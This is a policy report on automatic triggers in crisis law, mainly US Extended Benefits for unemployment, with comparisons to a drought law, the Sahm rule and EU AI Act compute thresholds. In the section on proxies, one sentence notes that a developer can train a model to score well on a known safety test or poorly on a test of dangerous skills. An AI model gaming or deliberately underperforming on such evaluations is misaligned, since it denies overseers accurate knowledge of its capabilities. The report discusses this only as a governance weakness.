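# Automatic triggers in crisis law: from unemployment benefits to AI compute thresholds

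## What an automatic trigger is and what it is made of

In the week ending 11 April 2020, Michigan's insured unemployment rate, averaged over 13 weeks, reached 5.10%, above the 5% threshold in federal law. This rate is the share of workers with unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* (2020), people in Michigan who had used up their regular benefits could claim extra weeks from 26 April, without a vote by any legislature.

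An automatic trigger is a rule, written in advance, that puts a measure into effect once a stated condition holds, without a new political decision. The Michigan trigger belongs to Extended Benefits (EB), a permanent US programme that adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Congress created it in 1970, as Kamin recounts in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (2017), to replace the temporary programmes it had been passing in each recession. Governments have since written similar rules for epidemics and for AI models above a certain size, and some AI companies have made conditional promises of the same form. In each case the hard part is choosing criteria that start the measure when it should start, keep it on for as long as people need it, and then end it.

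### The parts of a trigger

Kamin divides a trigger into "trigger conditions" and "trigger consequences". This division is enough to recognise a trigger, but drafting one requires at least seven separate choices. A hypothetical drought law illustrates these choices.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | The invented drought law |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Which quantity to measure | Water in the region's main reservoir, as a share of capacity |
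| Threshold | The value at which the trigger fires | Below 40%, and also below 80% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years |
| Measurement window | The period over which to average | Four weekly readings |
| Certifying body | Who reads the indicator and declares that the condition holds | The hydrology office, every Monday |
| Consequence | What then happens | Farms' irrigation allowances fall by 20% one week later |
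| Exit rule | When the measure ends | The average is back at 50% or more, and at least eight weeks have passed |
| Procedure for revision | Who may change the numbers, and when | The legislature every five years, or sooner if engineers enlarge the dam |

Suppose the reservoir's weekly readings are 46, 42, 38 and 35%. Their average is just over the 40% threshold, so nothing happens, although the last two readings were below it. In the fifth week the reservoir drops to 33% and the four-week average falls to 37%. That is also less than 80% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years (80% of 60% is 48%), so both conditions are met. The hydrology office certifies the result on Monday, and the farms' water allowances fall a week later. A rule based on single readings would have fired in week three. Averaging delays the trigger by two weeks here, but it prevents one odd reading from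 reducing the allowances.

Rain then lifts the average to 44%. The cut stays in force until the average reaches the exit line of 50%. If the entry and exit lines were both at 40%, a reservoir hovering around that level would switch the measure on and off every few weeks. EB handles the same problem with minimum periods. When Indiana's insured rate slipped to 4.85% in October 2020, its extended benefits ended on 14 November, and the U.S. Department of Labor announced that the state would stay "off" for at least 13 weeks. The drawback is that if unemployment rises again during those weeks, the extended benefits cannot resume.

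The comparison with earlier years is called a look-back. It keeps the drought law from taking effect every September, when reservoirs are always low. But it can fail in a long crisis. If the previous two years were also dry and averaged 40%, the look-back threshold falls to 32%, and a reservoir at 35% no longer activates the trigger, even though the region is in its third year of drought.

That would be a miss, a crisis in which the trigger does not fire. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the trigger fires without a crisis. For example, engineers drain the reservoir for repairs, and farms lose water in a wet year. Something close to a false alarm happened in the United States in 2024. Economists had proposed paying out stimulus whenever the three-month average of national unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, a test called the Sahm rule.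 *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, shows the measure at 0.53 points in July 2024, above the threshold through September, and back down at 0.43 in October and November. If Congress had adopted the proposal, the payments would have gone out, although the report counts no US recession after the one in 2020.

Certification can lag behind the data. The District of Columbia crossed an Extended Benefits (EB) threshold on data released on 19 June 2020. The notice granting its unemployed up to 20 extra weeks instead of 13 appeared in the official gazette on 24 November, and the increase applied retroactively from 5 July.

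### Three arrangements that share the name

EB and the drought law take effect when conditions get worse and end when they improve. A compute threshold instead sorts AI models into those a rule covers and those it does not, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Even if nothing has gone wrong, the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report any serious incidents. The number of operations used to train a model cannot fall later, so an exit rule like EB's, which depends on the indicator improving, would never take effect. The question is instead whether the threshold still picks out the right models.

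In 2024, countries added a level of alarm called the pandemic emergency to the International Health Regulations. The regulations set its criteria in advance, but the head of the World Health Organization, rather than a measurement, determines whether an outbreak meets them.

Only unemployment benefits and compute thresholds are automatic in the strict sense, because the law sets in advance what follows from a given number. A pandemic emergency depends on the head of the WHO deciding whether the situation qualifies as one. Unemployment benefits also involve an official, since US law leaves it to the Secretary of Labor to determine each state's total unemployment rate, as a 2016 rule in the Federal Register notes, but the Secretary does not decide what follows from that rate.

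Some triggers start automatically but then depend on somebody to act. GAO's *Mandatory Spending* (2006) calls their responses "soft" and those that take effect by themselves "hard". Its example of a soft response comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. If the programme's trustees project in two consecutive years that general tax revenue will cover more than 45% of its spending within a seven-year period, the President must send Congress a proposal, which Congress may ignore. Kamin calls such devices alarm bells and treats them as a fallback for when nobody can specify the right response in advance.

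### The case for deciding in advance

The plainest argument for automatic triggers is speed. GAO observes that the committee that officially dates US recessions usually identifies the start of one several months late, because it waits for data that will not need major revision. A legislature that waits for the same certainty and then negotiates would act even later. Under EB, ten states met the trigger threshold in the week ending 16 May 2020, and the U.S. Department of Labor made extended benefits available in all ten from 31 May. Kamin adds that opponents can do little to hold up a preset adjustment in court, whereas lawsuits can delay an agency's decision for a long time.

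Keeping aid in place matters as much as starting it quickly. Congress renewed unemployment aid 13 times in the Great Recession that began in 2007, according to Representative Don Beyer, and the two chambers fought over each renewal. In early 2021, when the relief bill before Congress again had fixed end dates, Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* cited that history and argued that benefits should end when unemployment has fallen far enough, whatever the date.

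Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession*, simulated the last two US recessions with an additional automatic programme in place of the stimulus that Congress passed. Under the assumptions they find most plausible, unemployment falls faster after the Great Recession. After the COVID recession, inflation rises much less, but unemployment is somewhat higher. Total borrowing over the two episodes is lower. They rightly call the estimates suggestive, because the inflation benefit nearly disappears if extra demand in 2021 mostly raised output rather than prices. The Great Recession result does not depend on the assumption about 2021, and it is the better evidence for triggers that stay on.

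Automatic triggers are also predictable, so households and firms can plan around them. Dynan and Elmendorf cite the economist Martin Feldstein's suggestion that people may cut their spending less if they expect prompt support, so a rule could help sustain spending even before it is triggered.

Setting a trigger in advance can also reduce political conflict. In a calm year, no legislator knows whose state will need the money or whose voters will bear the restriction, so legislators can argue about the rule rather than about who gains from it. *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers* (Weaver 1989) lists the wish to reduce conflict among the reasons governments choose triggers. But this effect may not last. In the 1990s, US budget law required Congress to offset new tax cuts and new entitlement spending or face automatic spending cuts. The rule held while both parties wanted a smaller deficit. Once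 surpluses arrived, Congress ordered the running tally reset to zero, and the automatic cuts that official forecasters had expected for 2001 never came. GAO concluded that a budget procedure cannot create agreement among people who no longer agree.

### The case against

March 2020 is the hardest example for advocates of automatic rules, and Dynan and Elmendorf, who favour more of them, raise it themselves. Before any official figure had moved, anyone could see that much of the economy was about to shut. Congress passed its largest relief act of the year by the end of that month, but Michigan's trigger did not fire until late April. A trigger can respond only to what its drafters thought to measure, and people sometimes know things that the data don't show.

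The same rise in unemployment can also have different causes. Customers may have stopped buying, in which case stimulus helps, or producers may be unable to supply, in which case stimulus mostly adds to inflation. A trigger tied to unemployment fires in both cases. Dynan and Elmendorf cite an estimate that demand shocks explain 60 to 80% of the variation in unemployment over two years. For the rest, the automatic response may be the wrong one. They suggest that a second condition on inflation would help, though drafters would have to get each added condition right. Kamin counts this difficulty among the drawbacks of triggers, because Congress has to find a good measure and agree on a response before it has seen the problem.

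Critics object that triggers are undemocratic because they spend money or restrict people on the authority of politicians who may have left office. A Tax Policy Center study of the federal budget criticizes spending revenue "without any vote by a current Congress", though its proposed remedies include more triggers to limit automatic growth. Kamin replies that every arrangement binds the future somehow. A law without a trigger locks in the old policy while circumstances change, and a law with an expiry date forces a later Congress to deal with the expiry. A later legislature can also override a trigger, and some rules allow waivers. Equitable Growth described triggers as "a backstop, not a replacement, for legislative action".

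Kamin's answer refutes the claim that triggers are uniquely undemocratic, but it is weaker against Weaver's finding that politicians choose triggers partly to constrain their successors and avoid blame. Voters can look up who voted how when a benefit lapses because Congress failed to renew it, but if it lapses because an average fell from 5.0 to 4.9%, everyone in office can blame the formula. Someone chose that formula, perhaps decades earlier, and the practical remedy is to revise it regularly and in public.

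### Proxies, and how they lose their meaning

A proxy is an indicator that drafters use because they cannot directly measure what matters, or cannot measure it in time. The reservoir level is a proxy for how short of water people will be in August. Training compute is a proxy for what an AI model can do. Developers can estimate compute before training begins and outsiders can check it afterwards, whereas tests of a model's abilities come late and have no standard method.

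Some proxies become less accurate over time even if nobody tries to evade them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute roughly every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a given model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, and a threshold that covered the original model could miss the new one.

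Others fail because people respond to them. Before the drought law existed, the reservoir was low when the region was dry, since nobody had a reason to manipulate its level. Once irrigation allowances depend on the level, the water company has a reason to pump in water from a smaller lake and hold the reading at 41%, just above the 40% threshold. The region is as dry as before, but the reading is no longer evidence of it. The drafters chose the threshold by looking at past droughts, when allowances didn't yet depend on the level. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

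Weaver found that using statistics as triggers often politicises the statistics. Congress, for example, reset the budget tally without changing the underlying finances. AI developers might find creative ways to count their training compute, or rely more on improvements made after the main training run, some of which add as much capability as a twentyfold increase in compute. Replacing compute with test scores would not remove the problem, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known safety test or badly on a test of dangerous skills.

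The best protection is an indicator that people cannot easily change without also changing what it stands for. The article on compute thresholds claims that training compute is such an indicator, because a frontier developer who uses much less of it gets a weaker model. That is a fair claim about two models trained in the same year by similar methods, but it is doubtful across several years of better algorithms. The AI Act therefore lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold. This can keep the proxy useful, but each change requires a new decision in which companies on either side of the threshold have a stake.

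## How US extended unemployment benefits switch on, and why they switched off during COVID-19

Extended Benefits (EB) also depend on a proxy, with Congress using unemployment rates to represent how scarce jobs are in each state. The Senate Finance Committee (1979) explained that when unemployment is high, people can reasonably expect to need more time to find work, so their benefits should last longer.

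EB is meant for people who have been out of work for a long time, but it switches on and off according to unemployment rates, which measure how many people are out of work. Early in a recession, total and long-term unemployment both rise. In the autumn of 2020, the unemployment rate fell while long-term unemployment rose, and EB ended in many states just as people who had lost their jobs in the spring began to need it.

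### The four tests

Most states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. After that, Extended Benefits (EB) continues the payments at the same weekly amount, and the federal government and the state normally split the cost. People can claim EB only while their state meets at least one of four tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) gives the current versions of these tests.

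| Test | States that use it | Threshold | Look-back | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic IUR test | All | IUR of at least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| 6% IUR test | Those that choose to | IUR of at least 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| 6.5% TUR test | Those that choose to | TUR of at least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
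| 8% TUR test | Those with the 6.5% TUR test | TUR of at least 8% | Same as for the 6.5% TUR test | Up to 20 |

The insured unemployment rate (IUR) triggered Michigan's extended benefits in April 2020. Under the *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970*, states calculate it by dividing the number of regular claims by the number of jobs that unemployment insurance covers. The jobs figure is always at least six months old, so short-run changes in the IUR come almost entirely from changes in the number of claims.

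The TUR, or total unemployment rate, is the familiar rate from the government's monthly household survey, seasonally adjusted and averaged over three months. It includes unemployed people who were self-employed, who have only just started looking for work or who never applied for benefits. The IUR leaves out all of these people, as well as anyone who has used up their regular benefits, even if they now receive EB, so a state's IUR is often much lower than its TUR.

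In the second year of a downturn, the TUR look-back is much easier to pass than the basic IUR one, because it requires a smaller increase and lets the state choose the more favourable of the two previous years. Suppose a rate was 4% two years ago and 8% last year. Under the basic IUR test, the state must exceed the average of the two years by a fifth, which is 7.2%. Under the TUR tests, it only has to be a tenth above the lower year, so 4.4% is enough.

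A state needs to pass only one test. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods* (2025), an EB period continues as long as any of the state's indicators is still on. EB starts in the third week after the first week in which the state passes a test, and it stops at the end of the third week after the first week in which the state fails them all. Once EB starts, it must last at least 13 weeks, the same minimum that applied when Indiana's benefits ended. The statute gives both unemployment rates the same delay, and the official dates for Minnesota match the statute, although the Congressional Research Service describes periods tied to the IUR as starting and ending immediately.

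When an EB period ends, everyone's payments stop together. A claimant who has received three of a possible 13 weeks loses the other ten.

### Minnesota in 2020

Minnesota's law included all four tests. In the week ending 18 April 2020, the state's insured unemployment rate reached 5.54%, more than 120% of its level in the previous two years. The U.S. Department of Labor announced that extended benefits would begin on 3 May. Survey data released on 17 July showed a total unemployment rate above 8%. From 2 August, according to the Department of Labor, Minnesotans could claim up to 20 weeks of extended benefits instead of 13.

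Every week the department publishes the readings for all states. In the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) effective 18 October, Minnesota had an IUR of 7.88% and a TUR of 7.9%. The four tests came out as follows:

- **Basic IUR test:** passed. The IUR stood at 932% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. That average was therefore about 0.85%, and the look-back required only about 1%.
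- **6% IUR test:** passed.
- **6.5% TUR test:** passed. The most favourable earlier year had a rate of about 2.9%, so the look-back required about 3.2%.
- **8% TUR test:** failed, by a tenth of a point.

Because of that tenth of a point, the maximum fell from 20 weeks of benefits back to 13 after 31 October. The higher maximum had been in effect for 13 weeks, the legal minimum.

Five weeks later, Minnesota met only the insured unemployment rate (IUR) test for Extended Benefits (EB). The U.S. Department of Labor's notice for 6 December listed the state's total unemployment rate (TUR) as 6.0%, too low for either TUR test, and its IUR as 5.00%, the minimum the law requires. The next weekly IUR was 4.80%, and the department ended EB in Minnesota on 19 December.

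### Why longer unemployment lowers the rate

The IUR can fall because people are finding jobs or because they have been unemployed for so long that they are no longer counted in it.

Suppose a state has one million insured jobs and 70,000 people on regular benefits, so its IUR is 7%. Over the next few months, nobody finds work. 35,000 people use up their regular benefits and move to an extension, while another 10,000 lose their jobs and file new claims. The total number of people on unemployment benefits rises to 80,000, or 8% of insured jobs. But the IUR falls to 4.5%, because it excludes the 35,000 who have been unemployed long enough to move to an extension. That fall ends EB unless the state passes a TUR test.

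In April 2021, Bell, Hedin and colleagues showed that something similar had happened in Minnesota. Their brief for the California Policy Lab at the University of California, *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, recalculated the state's IUR to also count people on EB and people on Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC), an extension that Congress had created in March 2020 for the duration of the pandemic. When the official rate fell to 4.80%, the recalculated rate was 7.41% and rising. In the last week of the programme, 25,302 Minnesotans collected EB.

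The timing was bad for people who had lost their jobs when the pandemic began. Claimants normally used up their regular benefits first, then PEUC, then EB. Someone who first claimed in the week beginning 22 March 2020 and received the full 26 weeks of regular benefits and 13 weeks of PEUC would have used up both on 19 December, the day EB ended. The count of 25,302 includes people who had already moved on to EB, such as those with fewer weeks of regular benefits, but not people who were about to move on to it.

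By one measure, Minnesota's economy was improving. The state's survey-based unemployment rate fell from 4.6% in October to 4.4% in November, which the Minnesota Department of Employment and Economic Development attributed to people moving into work (*Minnesota’s Unemployment Rate Falls to 4.4% in November*, 2020). The agency had collected the data before the new 21 November limits on in-person service. Bell and colleagues note that household surveys missed part of the damage during the pandemic, because many people had stopped looking for work and interviewers undercounted temporary layoffs. Even when total unemployment does fall, the number of people unemployed for six months or longer can rise. EB is for the long-term unemployed, but the IUR stops counting them as soon as they become eligible.

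### How the exclusion entered the law

The 1970 design did not have this flaw. The exclusion came with the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981, signed that August, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-82* (1981), which told state agencies about the new rules. Bell and colleagues date the change to a budget law of 1980 and to the Reagan administration, but Reagan took office only in January 1981. The similarly named act of 1980 had tightened other parts of EB, including the requirement to search for work.

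Besides excluding people on extended benefits from the IUR count, the 1981 act made EB harder to start in two other ways. It abolished the national trigger, under which a high national IUR could turn on EB in every state at once. It also raised the states' thresholds by one percentage point, from 4 to 5% for the test with a look-back and from 5 to 6% for the test without one. Stephen Woodbury, an economist quoted by Bell and colleagues, summarised a view among scholars that the changes of that period "very nearly disabled the program". The timing was also poor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014), a recession had begun in July 1981, a month before the act became law.

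A reasonable argument for leaving extended claimants out is that counting them could help keep EB switched on once it starts. People who would have left the count when their regular benefits ran out would stay in it, which would raise the indicator. In the example above, the 35,000 people on extensions would add 3.5 percentage points to the rate.

But excluding extended claimants from the IUR removes too many people. They are still unemployed and, under EB, must still show that they are looking for work. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2013, an average of 26% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits, while 40% received benefits of some kind, including extensions. The IUR therefore missed about a third of the people on unemployment benefits. A drafter worried about the feedback could count extended claimants and set a higher exit threshold to compensate.

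### How many people lost benefits early

During 2020, every state except South Dakota, which had last paid EB in January 1981, entered an EB period. The basic IUR test triggered most of the early periods because claims data arrive weekly. In California, for example, the IUR turned on EB in May, and the survey-based TUR raised the maximum to 20 weeks only from 7 June. A larger share of unemployed people than usual also claimed benefits, which raised the IUR and triggered EB in states that had no TUR test.

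The programme then shrank quickly. On 18 October, 44 of the 53 states and territories with unemployment insurance were paying EB. The number fell to 33 by 6 December and 24 by 20 December.

Bell and colleagues repeated the Minnesota calculation for every state and territory to find out how many of these endings the exclusion could explain. They added weeks claimed under EB and PEUC to the Department of Labor's weekly claims data, then looked for places where EB had ended although the recalculated IUR would have kept it on. They left out Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary programme mainly for self-employed people and others without regular coverage, to keep the results comparable with earlier years.

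The brief's title and summary give 33 states and territories where EB ended early, but its detailed analysis, which uses data up to 28 March 2021, gives 32. At least 314,841 people in those places had been on EB before it ended. This total is the sum of each place's highest weekly number of EB claimants within a month of the shut-off.

This figure is a lower bound on the number of people affected, since it leaves out everyone who would have moved on to EB later. Many people who lost EB could go back to PEUC after Congress lengthened it from 13 to 24 weeks on 27 December 2020 and to 53 weeks in March 2021. Bell and colleagues say they cannot tell how many had used up all their benefits.

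The loss also depended on when EB ended. In Minnesota the legal gap between EB and the additional weeks of PEUC was about one week. In Alabama EB ended on 26 September, when almost 30% of the state's claimants were on it, and Congress did not add weeks to PEUC until three months later. Some people may have been able to switch to PUA. The Oregon Employment Department suggested this to claimants when the state's maximum fell from 20 to 13 weeks in December. However, they had to be out of work for a reason connected with COVID-19, and PUA was due to expire on 26 December.

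Whether extended benefits ended too early also depends on which unemployment rate one trusts. The two official rates can be compared using the Department of Labor's notice for 20 December.

| State | IUR | TUR | TUR tests in state law | EB on 20 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 4.61% | 5.0% | Yes | Off |
| Maryland | 4.37% | 7.4% | No | Off |
| Florida | 2.83% | 6.7% | No | Off |
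| Texas | 4.84% | 7.8% | Yes | On |
| North Carolina | 2.19% | 6.5% | Yes | On |
| Georgia | 7.42% | 5.5% | Yes | On |

Maryland and Texas had similar unemployment rates, but only Texas had the total unemployment rate (TUR) tests in its law. North Carolina kept Extended Benefits (EB) with a lower insured unemployment rate (IUR) than Florida's. In Georgia, by contrast, the IUR kept EB on when the TUR alone would have ended it.

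Of the 29 states and territories without EB on that date, only six had a TUR of 6.5% or more: Arizona, Arkansas, Florida, Maryland, Mississippi and West Virginia. None had adopted the TUR tests. EB ended too soon in these states even when judged by the standard unemployment rate, which is the strongest evidence against relying on the IUR alone. In the other 23, including Minnesota, the argument that EB ended too soon depends on the recalculated IUR, or on the view that surveys understated unemployment during the pandemic.

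Using both indicators did not always keep EB on. Michigan, the first example in this report, had adopted the TUR tests by the time its IUR fell below 5%. In March 2021 its IUR was 4.5% and its TUR was 6.4%, just below the 6.5% threshold, and the Department of Labor announced that EB would end on 17 April. According to Bell and colleagues, 10.3% of Michigan's workers were then still claiming regular or extended benefits, only slightly less than in November.

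### California in 2012: high unemployment that had stopped rising

The look-back caused a different failure after the Great Recession. In March 2009, when California's total unemployment rate was 9.7%, the Department of Labor announced that the state would pay 20 weeks of extended benefits. The programme ended in May 2012, when the rate was 10.9%, higher than when the benefits started and far above the 8% threshold.

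California failed the look-back because its earlier rates were also high, the same problem the invented drought law had in its third dry year. A rate of 10.9% passes only if the rate in one of the comparison years was about 9.9% or lower. Congress had temporarily let states compare with the previous three years instead of two, but by the spring of 2012 unemployment had been very high in all three.

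The 6% IUR test, which has no look-back, could have kept EB going. But California's IUR was only 3.89%, because it excludes people on extensions and many of the state's unemployed had moved to them. Bell and colleagues calculate that including these people would have raised the rate to 7.56%, and they estimate that it would have stayed above 6% until about September. Nearly 100,000 Californians lost EB in May. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the way the IUR counts claimants, but EB ended only because the look-back had also ended eligibility under the TUR.

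According to research that Bell and colleagues cite, the look-back exists mainly because it is costly and difficult to adjust each state's weekly claims for seasonal patterns, such as a rise every winter in some states. That explains the look-back for the insured unemployment rate (IUR), but not the one for the total unemployment rate (TUR), which statisticians have already adjusted for the season.

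The TUR look-back also screens out places where unemployment is always high. Puerto Rico had a TUR of 8.7% just before the pandemic, about the same as a year earlier and lower than two years earlier, so it would have failed the TUR tests if it had adopted them. This is defensible in a programme meant for downturns, since EB would otherwise become a permanent extension of regular benefits in such places. But a comparison with two or three previous years cannot distinguish a permanently weak labour market from a long slump like California's in 2012, which was caused by a recession that had begun less than five years earlier.

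Congress discovered this problem soon after creating EB. To keep the automatic programme running, it had to pass seven laws between October 1972 and October 1976 that suspended or relaxed the 120% requirement. The last allowed states to drop the requirement permanently once their IUR reached 5%, which is the origin of today's 6% test. Congress had to intervene again in December 2010 with the three-year comparison, which expired at the end of 2013.

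### The programmes that ended on a date

In March 2020, Congress created PEUC, PUA and a weekly supplement to all unemployment benefits, and gave each an expiry date instead of tying it to an indicator. These programs provided most of the extra help for unemployed people during the pandemic.

The $600 weekly supplement lapsed first, on 25 July 2020. President Trump then used disaster-relief law to pay a smaller supplement for up to six weeks. Congress renewed the original supplement five months after it lapsed, at $300 a week. None of these dates depended on a measure of unemployment.

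PEUC and PUA expired on 26 December 2020, a week after Minnesota's EB. The next day, Trump signed the law that renewed them. Legally the interruption was very short, but state agencies had to reprogram old computer systems before they could pay. Bell and colleagues report that about 185,000 Californians used up their benefits early because of the lapse and could not certify for further payments until March 2021.

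In Minnesota, the formula ended EB on 19 December, before Congress had passed new weeks of PEUC, so people who lost EB could not turn to them. MPR News' *Stimulus estimated to help record number of Minnesotans on unemployment* (2020) reported that on 28 December the state's employment commissioner, Steve Grove, said aid was ready for many of those facing a gap. A bill published by the Minnesota House of Representatives proposed state-funded benefits for people who had exhausted PEUC or EB and could get no other federal help. On 8 January the state agency was still explaining how it would introduce the 11 additional weeks of PEUC, according to the Minnesota Department of Employment and Economic Development's *DEED Update on Unemployment Insurance Federal Stimulus Package* (2021).

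The same December law also relaxed EB's 13-week waiting period. The Department of Labor told states they could disregard it for weeks between November 2020 and the end of 2021 if their own law allowed it. The wait was poorly suited to a winter when governments might close businesses again at short notice.

The expiry dates did not clearly work better than the trigger. PEUC supported many of the people whom EB had dropped, but only because Congress acted, and it acted a day late. The temporary programme of the Great Recession had lapsed five times. Expiry dates also applied to every state regardless of its unemployment rate. The pandemic programmes ended across the country by early September 2021, while New Jersey, which had started EB on 3 May 2020, continued to pay it until 9 April 2022, seven months longer.

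New Jersey was the last state to pay Extended Benefits (EB). Bell and colleagues had asked Congress to count people on benefit extensions in the insured unemployment rate (IUR). In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the IUR still excluded them, that the mandatory 5% test still used a two-year look-back, and that the total unemployment rate (TUR) tests were still optional for states. In the next recession, states will face the same tests as Minnesota did in 2020.

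## Choosing the threshold: early warnings, false alarms and missed crises

Minnesota lost its extended benefits in December 2020 because its insured unemployment rate was 4.80% and federal law required 5%. A threshold of 4.5% would have kept the payments going a little longer, but it would also have triggered them in places and years where jobs were not especially scarce. Lowering a threshold reduces missed crises but adds false alarms, so drafters need a way to decide how many of each to accept.

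### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the latest reading of an indicator implies a probability p that a crisis is coming. Let C_F be the harm from a false alarm, where the government acts but no crisis comes, so it has wasted money or restricted people for nothing. Let C_M be the harm from a miss, measured as how much more people suffer in a crisis if the government does nothing than if it had acted.

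Acting turns out to be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Waiting turns out to be wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_M. The government should act when waiting has the higher expected cost:

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, or equivalently p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed crisis does 9, the government should act when the probability of a crisis is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At a probability of 20%, the expected harm is 0.8 from acting and 1.8 from waiting, so it should act. At 5%, the expected harm is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from waiting, so it should wait.

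A law cannot use this cut-off directly because nobody publishes p, so drafters have to find the value of the indicator at which p passes 10%. Suppose a country's economists have checked how often a recession followed each rise in unemployment.

| Rise above the recent low | Share of cases followed by a recession |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 4% |
| 0.3 points | 12% |
| 0.4 points | 30% |
| 0.5 points | 75% |

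If missing a recession is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.3 points. Of every 100 readings at that value, 88 would be false alarms and 12 would be real recessions, but missing those 12 would be as bad as 108 false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad, the trigger should fire only when a recession is at least 50% likely, which puts the threshold at 0.5 points. A well-chosen threshold can therefore produce many false alarms, so a single one is weak evidence that the threshold is wrong.

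Economists who design recession indicators often aim for no false alarms. Employ America, an economic policy think tank, pointed out in a commentary that some risk of recession remains even when an indicator designed this way is below its threshold. It considers such indicators useful for responding to a recession but much less useful for preventing one. A threshold that never produces a false alarm makes sense only if false alarms do far more harm than missed crises.

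The rule also assumes that the government decides only once, although next month will bring another reading. Suppose the government will know for certain by then whether a crisis has begun, and a month's delay does 2 units of harm instead of 9. The cut-off rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. A measure can therefore have a higher threshold if starting it late does little harm.

Statistical agencies revise unemployment figures, but a trigger has to use the figures available at the time. A threshold that would have performed well on revised data may therefore do worse in practice. Recessions are also rare, so any estimate of p is based on few cases.

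Finally, C_F is not a fixed number. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) studies five decades of extensions by comparing states that chose different EB options. It finds that extending benefits has substantial effects on unemployment when benefits start out short, but minimal effects when they already last a long time, as they did in the Great Recession. An early trigger adds weeks while benefits are still short. However, few people stay unemployed for more than 26 weeks when jobs are plentiful, so few would use the extra weeks offered after a false alarm. By this reasoning, a mistaken benefit extension costs much less than a mistaken stimulus payment to every household.

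### Level triggers and change triggers

Most of the debate over unemployment thresholds is about what to compare the rate with. A level trigger fires when the rate reaches a fixed value, such as 6.5%, while a change trigger fires when the rate has risen by a set amount from any starting point.

Level triggers can be slow when unemployment starts low. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (2022) that the national rate did not cross 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. Under a trigger set at that level, people who were already long-term unemployed when the recession began would have had to wait until then for help. Claudia Sahm, the economist behind the best-known change trigger, argued in an interview quoted in Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) that the change over the past year is the real warning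 sign, because countries can enter a recession with either high or low unemployment.

A change trigger is much worse for deciding when to stop. If unemployment rises and then stays high, the measured rise returns to zero after a little over a year. The look-back in Extended Benefits (EB) showed the same weakness in California in 2012.

One solution is to measure unemployment from a fixed starting point. Sahm proposed annual stimulus payments that start after a rise in unemployment. According to Equitable Growth, they would continue as long as the national rate stayed two percentage points above its level at the first payment. If the rate was 4% at the first payment, later payments would require a rate of 6%, however long the slump lasted.

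Another approach is to estimate what is normal for each state. Jason Furman, a former chair of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, and two co-authors designed such a trigger for federal health funding. A state would qualify when its unemployment rate was more than one percentage point above the 25th percentile of its rates over the previous 15 years. If a state's rate had been 4% or lower for a quarter of that time, its threshold would be 5%. A state with permanently high unemployment would have a higher threshold, so it would not qualify all the time. Three bad years would also affect the threshold less than they affect EB's look-back, because they would make up only a fifth of the comparison period.

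### The Sahm rule and its 2024 signal

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value of the previous 12 months. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses the figures available at the time, before revisions.

The Sahm rule's July 2024 reading of 0.53 points was the gap between a three-month average unemployment rate of 4.13% and an earlier low of 3.60%, according to *The Sahm Rule Explained*, an article by the data vendor DatasetIQ. Stansberry Research, an investment newsletter publisher, put the peak at 0.57 points in August.

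Sahm doubted the signal. Shortly before it came, she argued that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were magnifying the rise in unemployment, and that a recession was not imminent although the risk had grown (Fortune, 2024). On the day of the signal, the headline of *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) quoted her as saying that "this time really could be different". Unemployment can rise when new arrivals look for work, even if no employer cuts jobs, and the indicator does not distinguish that rise from any other.

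The Congressional Research Service (2024) added that no theory explains why half a point should mark a recession. The rule describes a pattern in a few past cases, and it may not continue. The economy was also still growing, at annual rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of 2024.

No recession followed that year or the next. As of April 2026, the committee that dates US recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to DatasetIQ. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) reports that the measure was 0.00 on 3 December 2026.

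Rounding may have pushed the indicator over the threshold. The agency publishes unemployment rates to one decimal place. Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule* reports that the commentator Mike Shedlock used more precise rates and got 0.49 for July, just below the threshold. A law based on the rule would need to specify how many decimal places to use, or let the certifying body decide.

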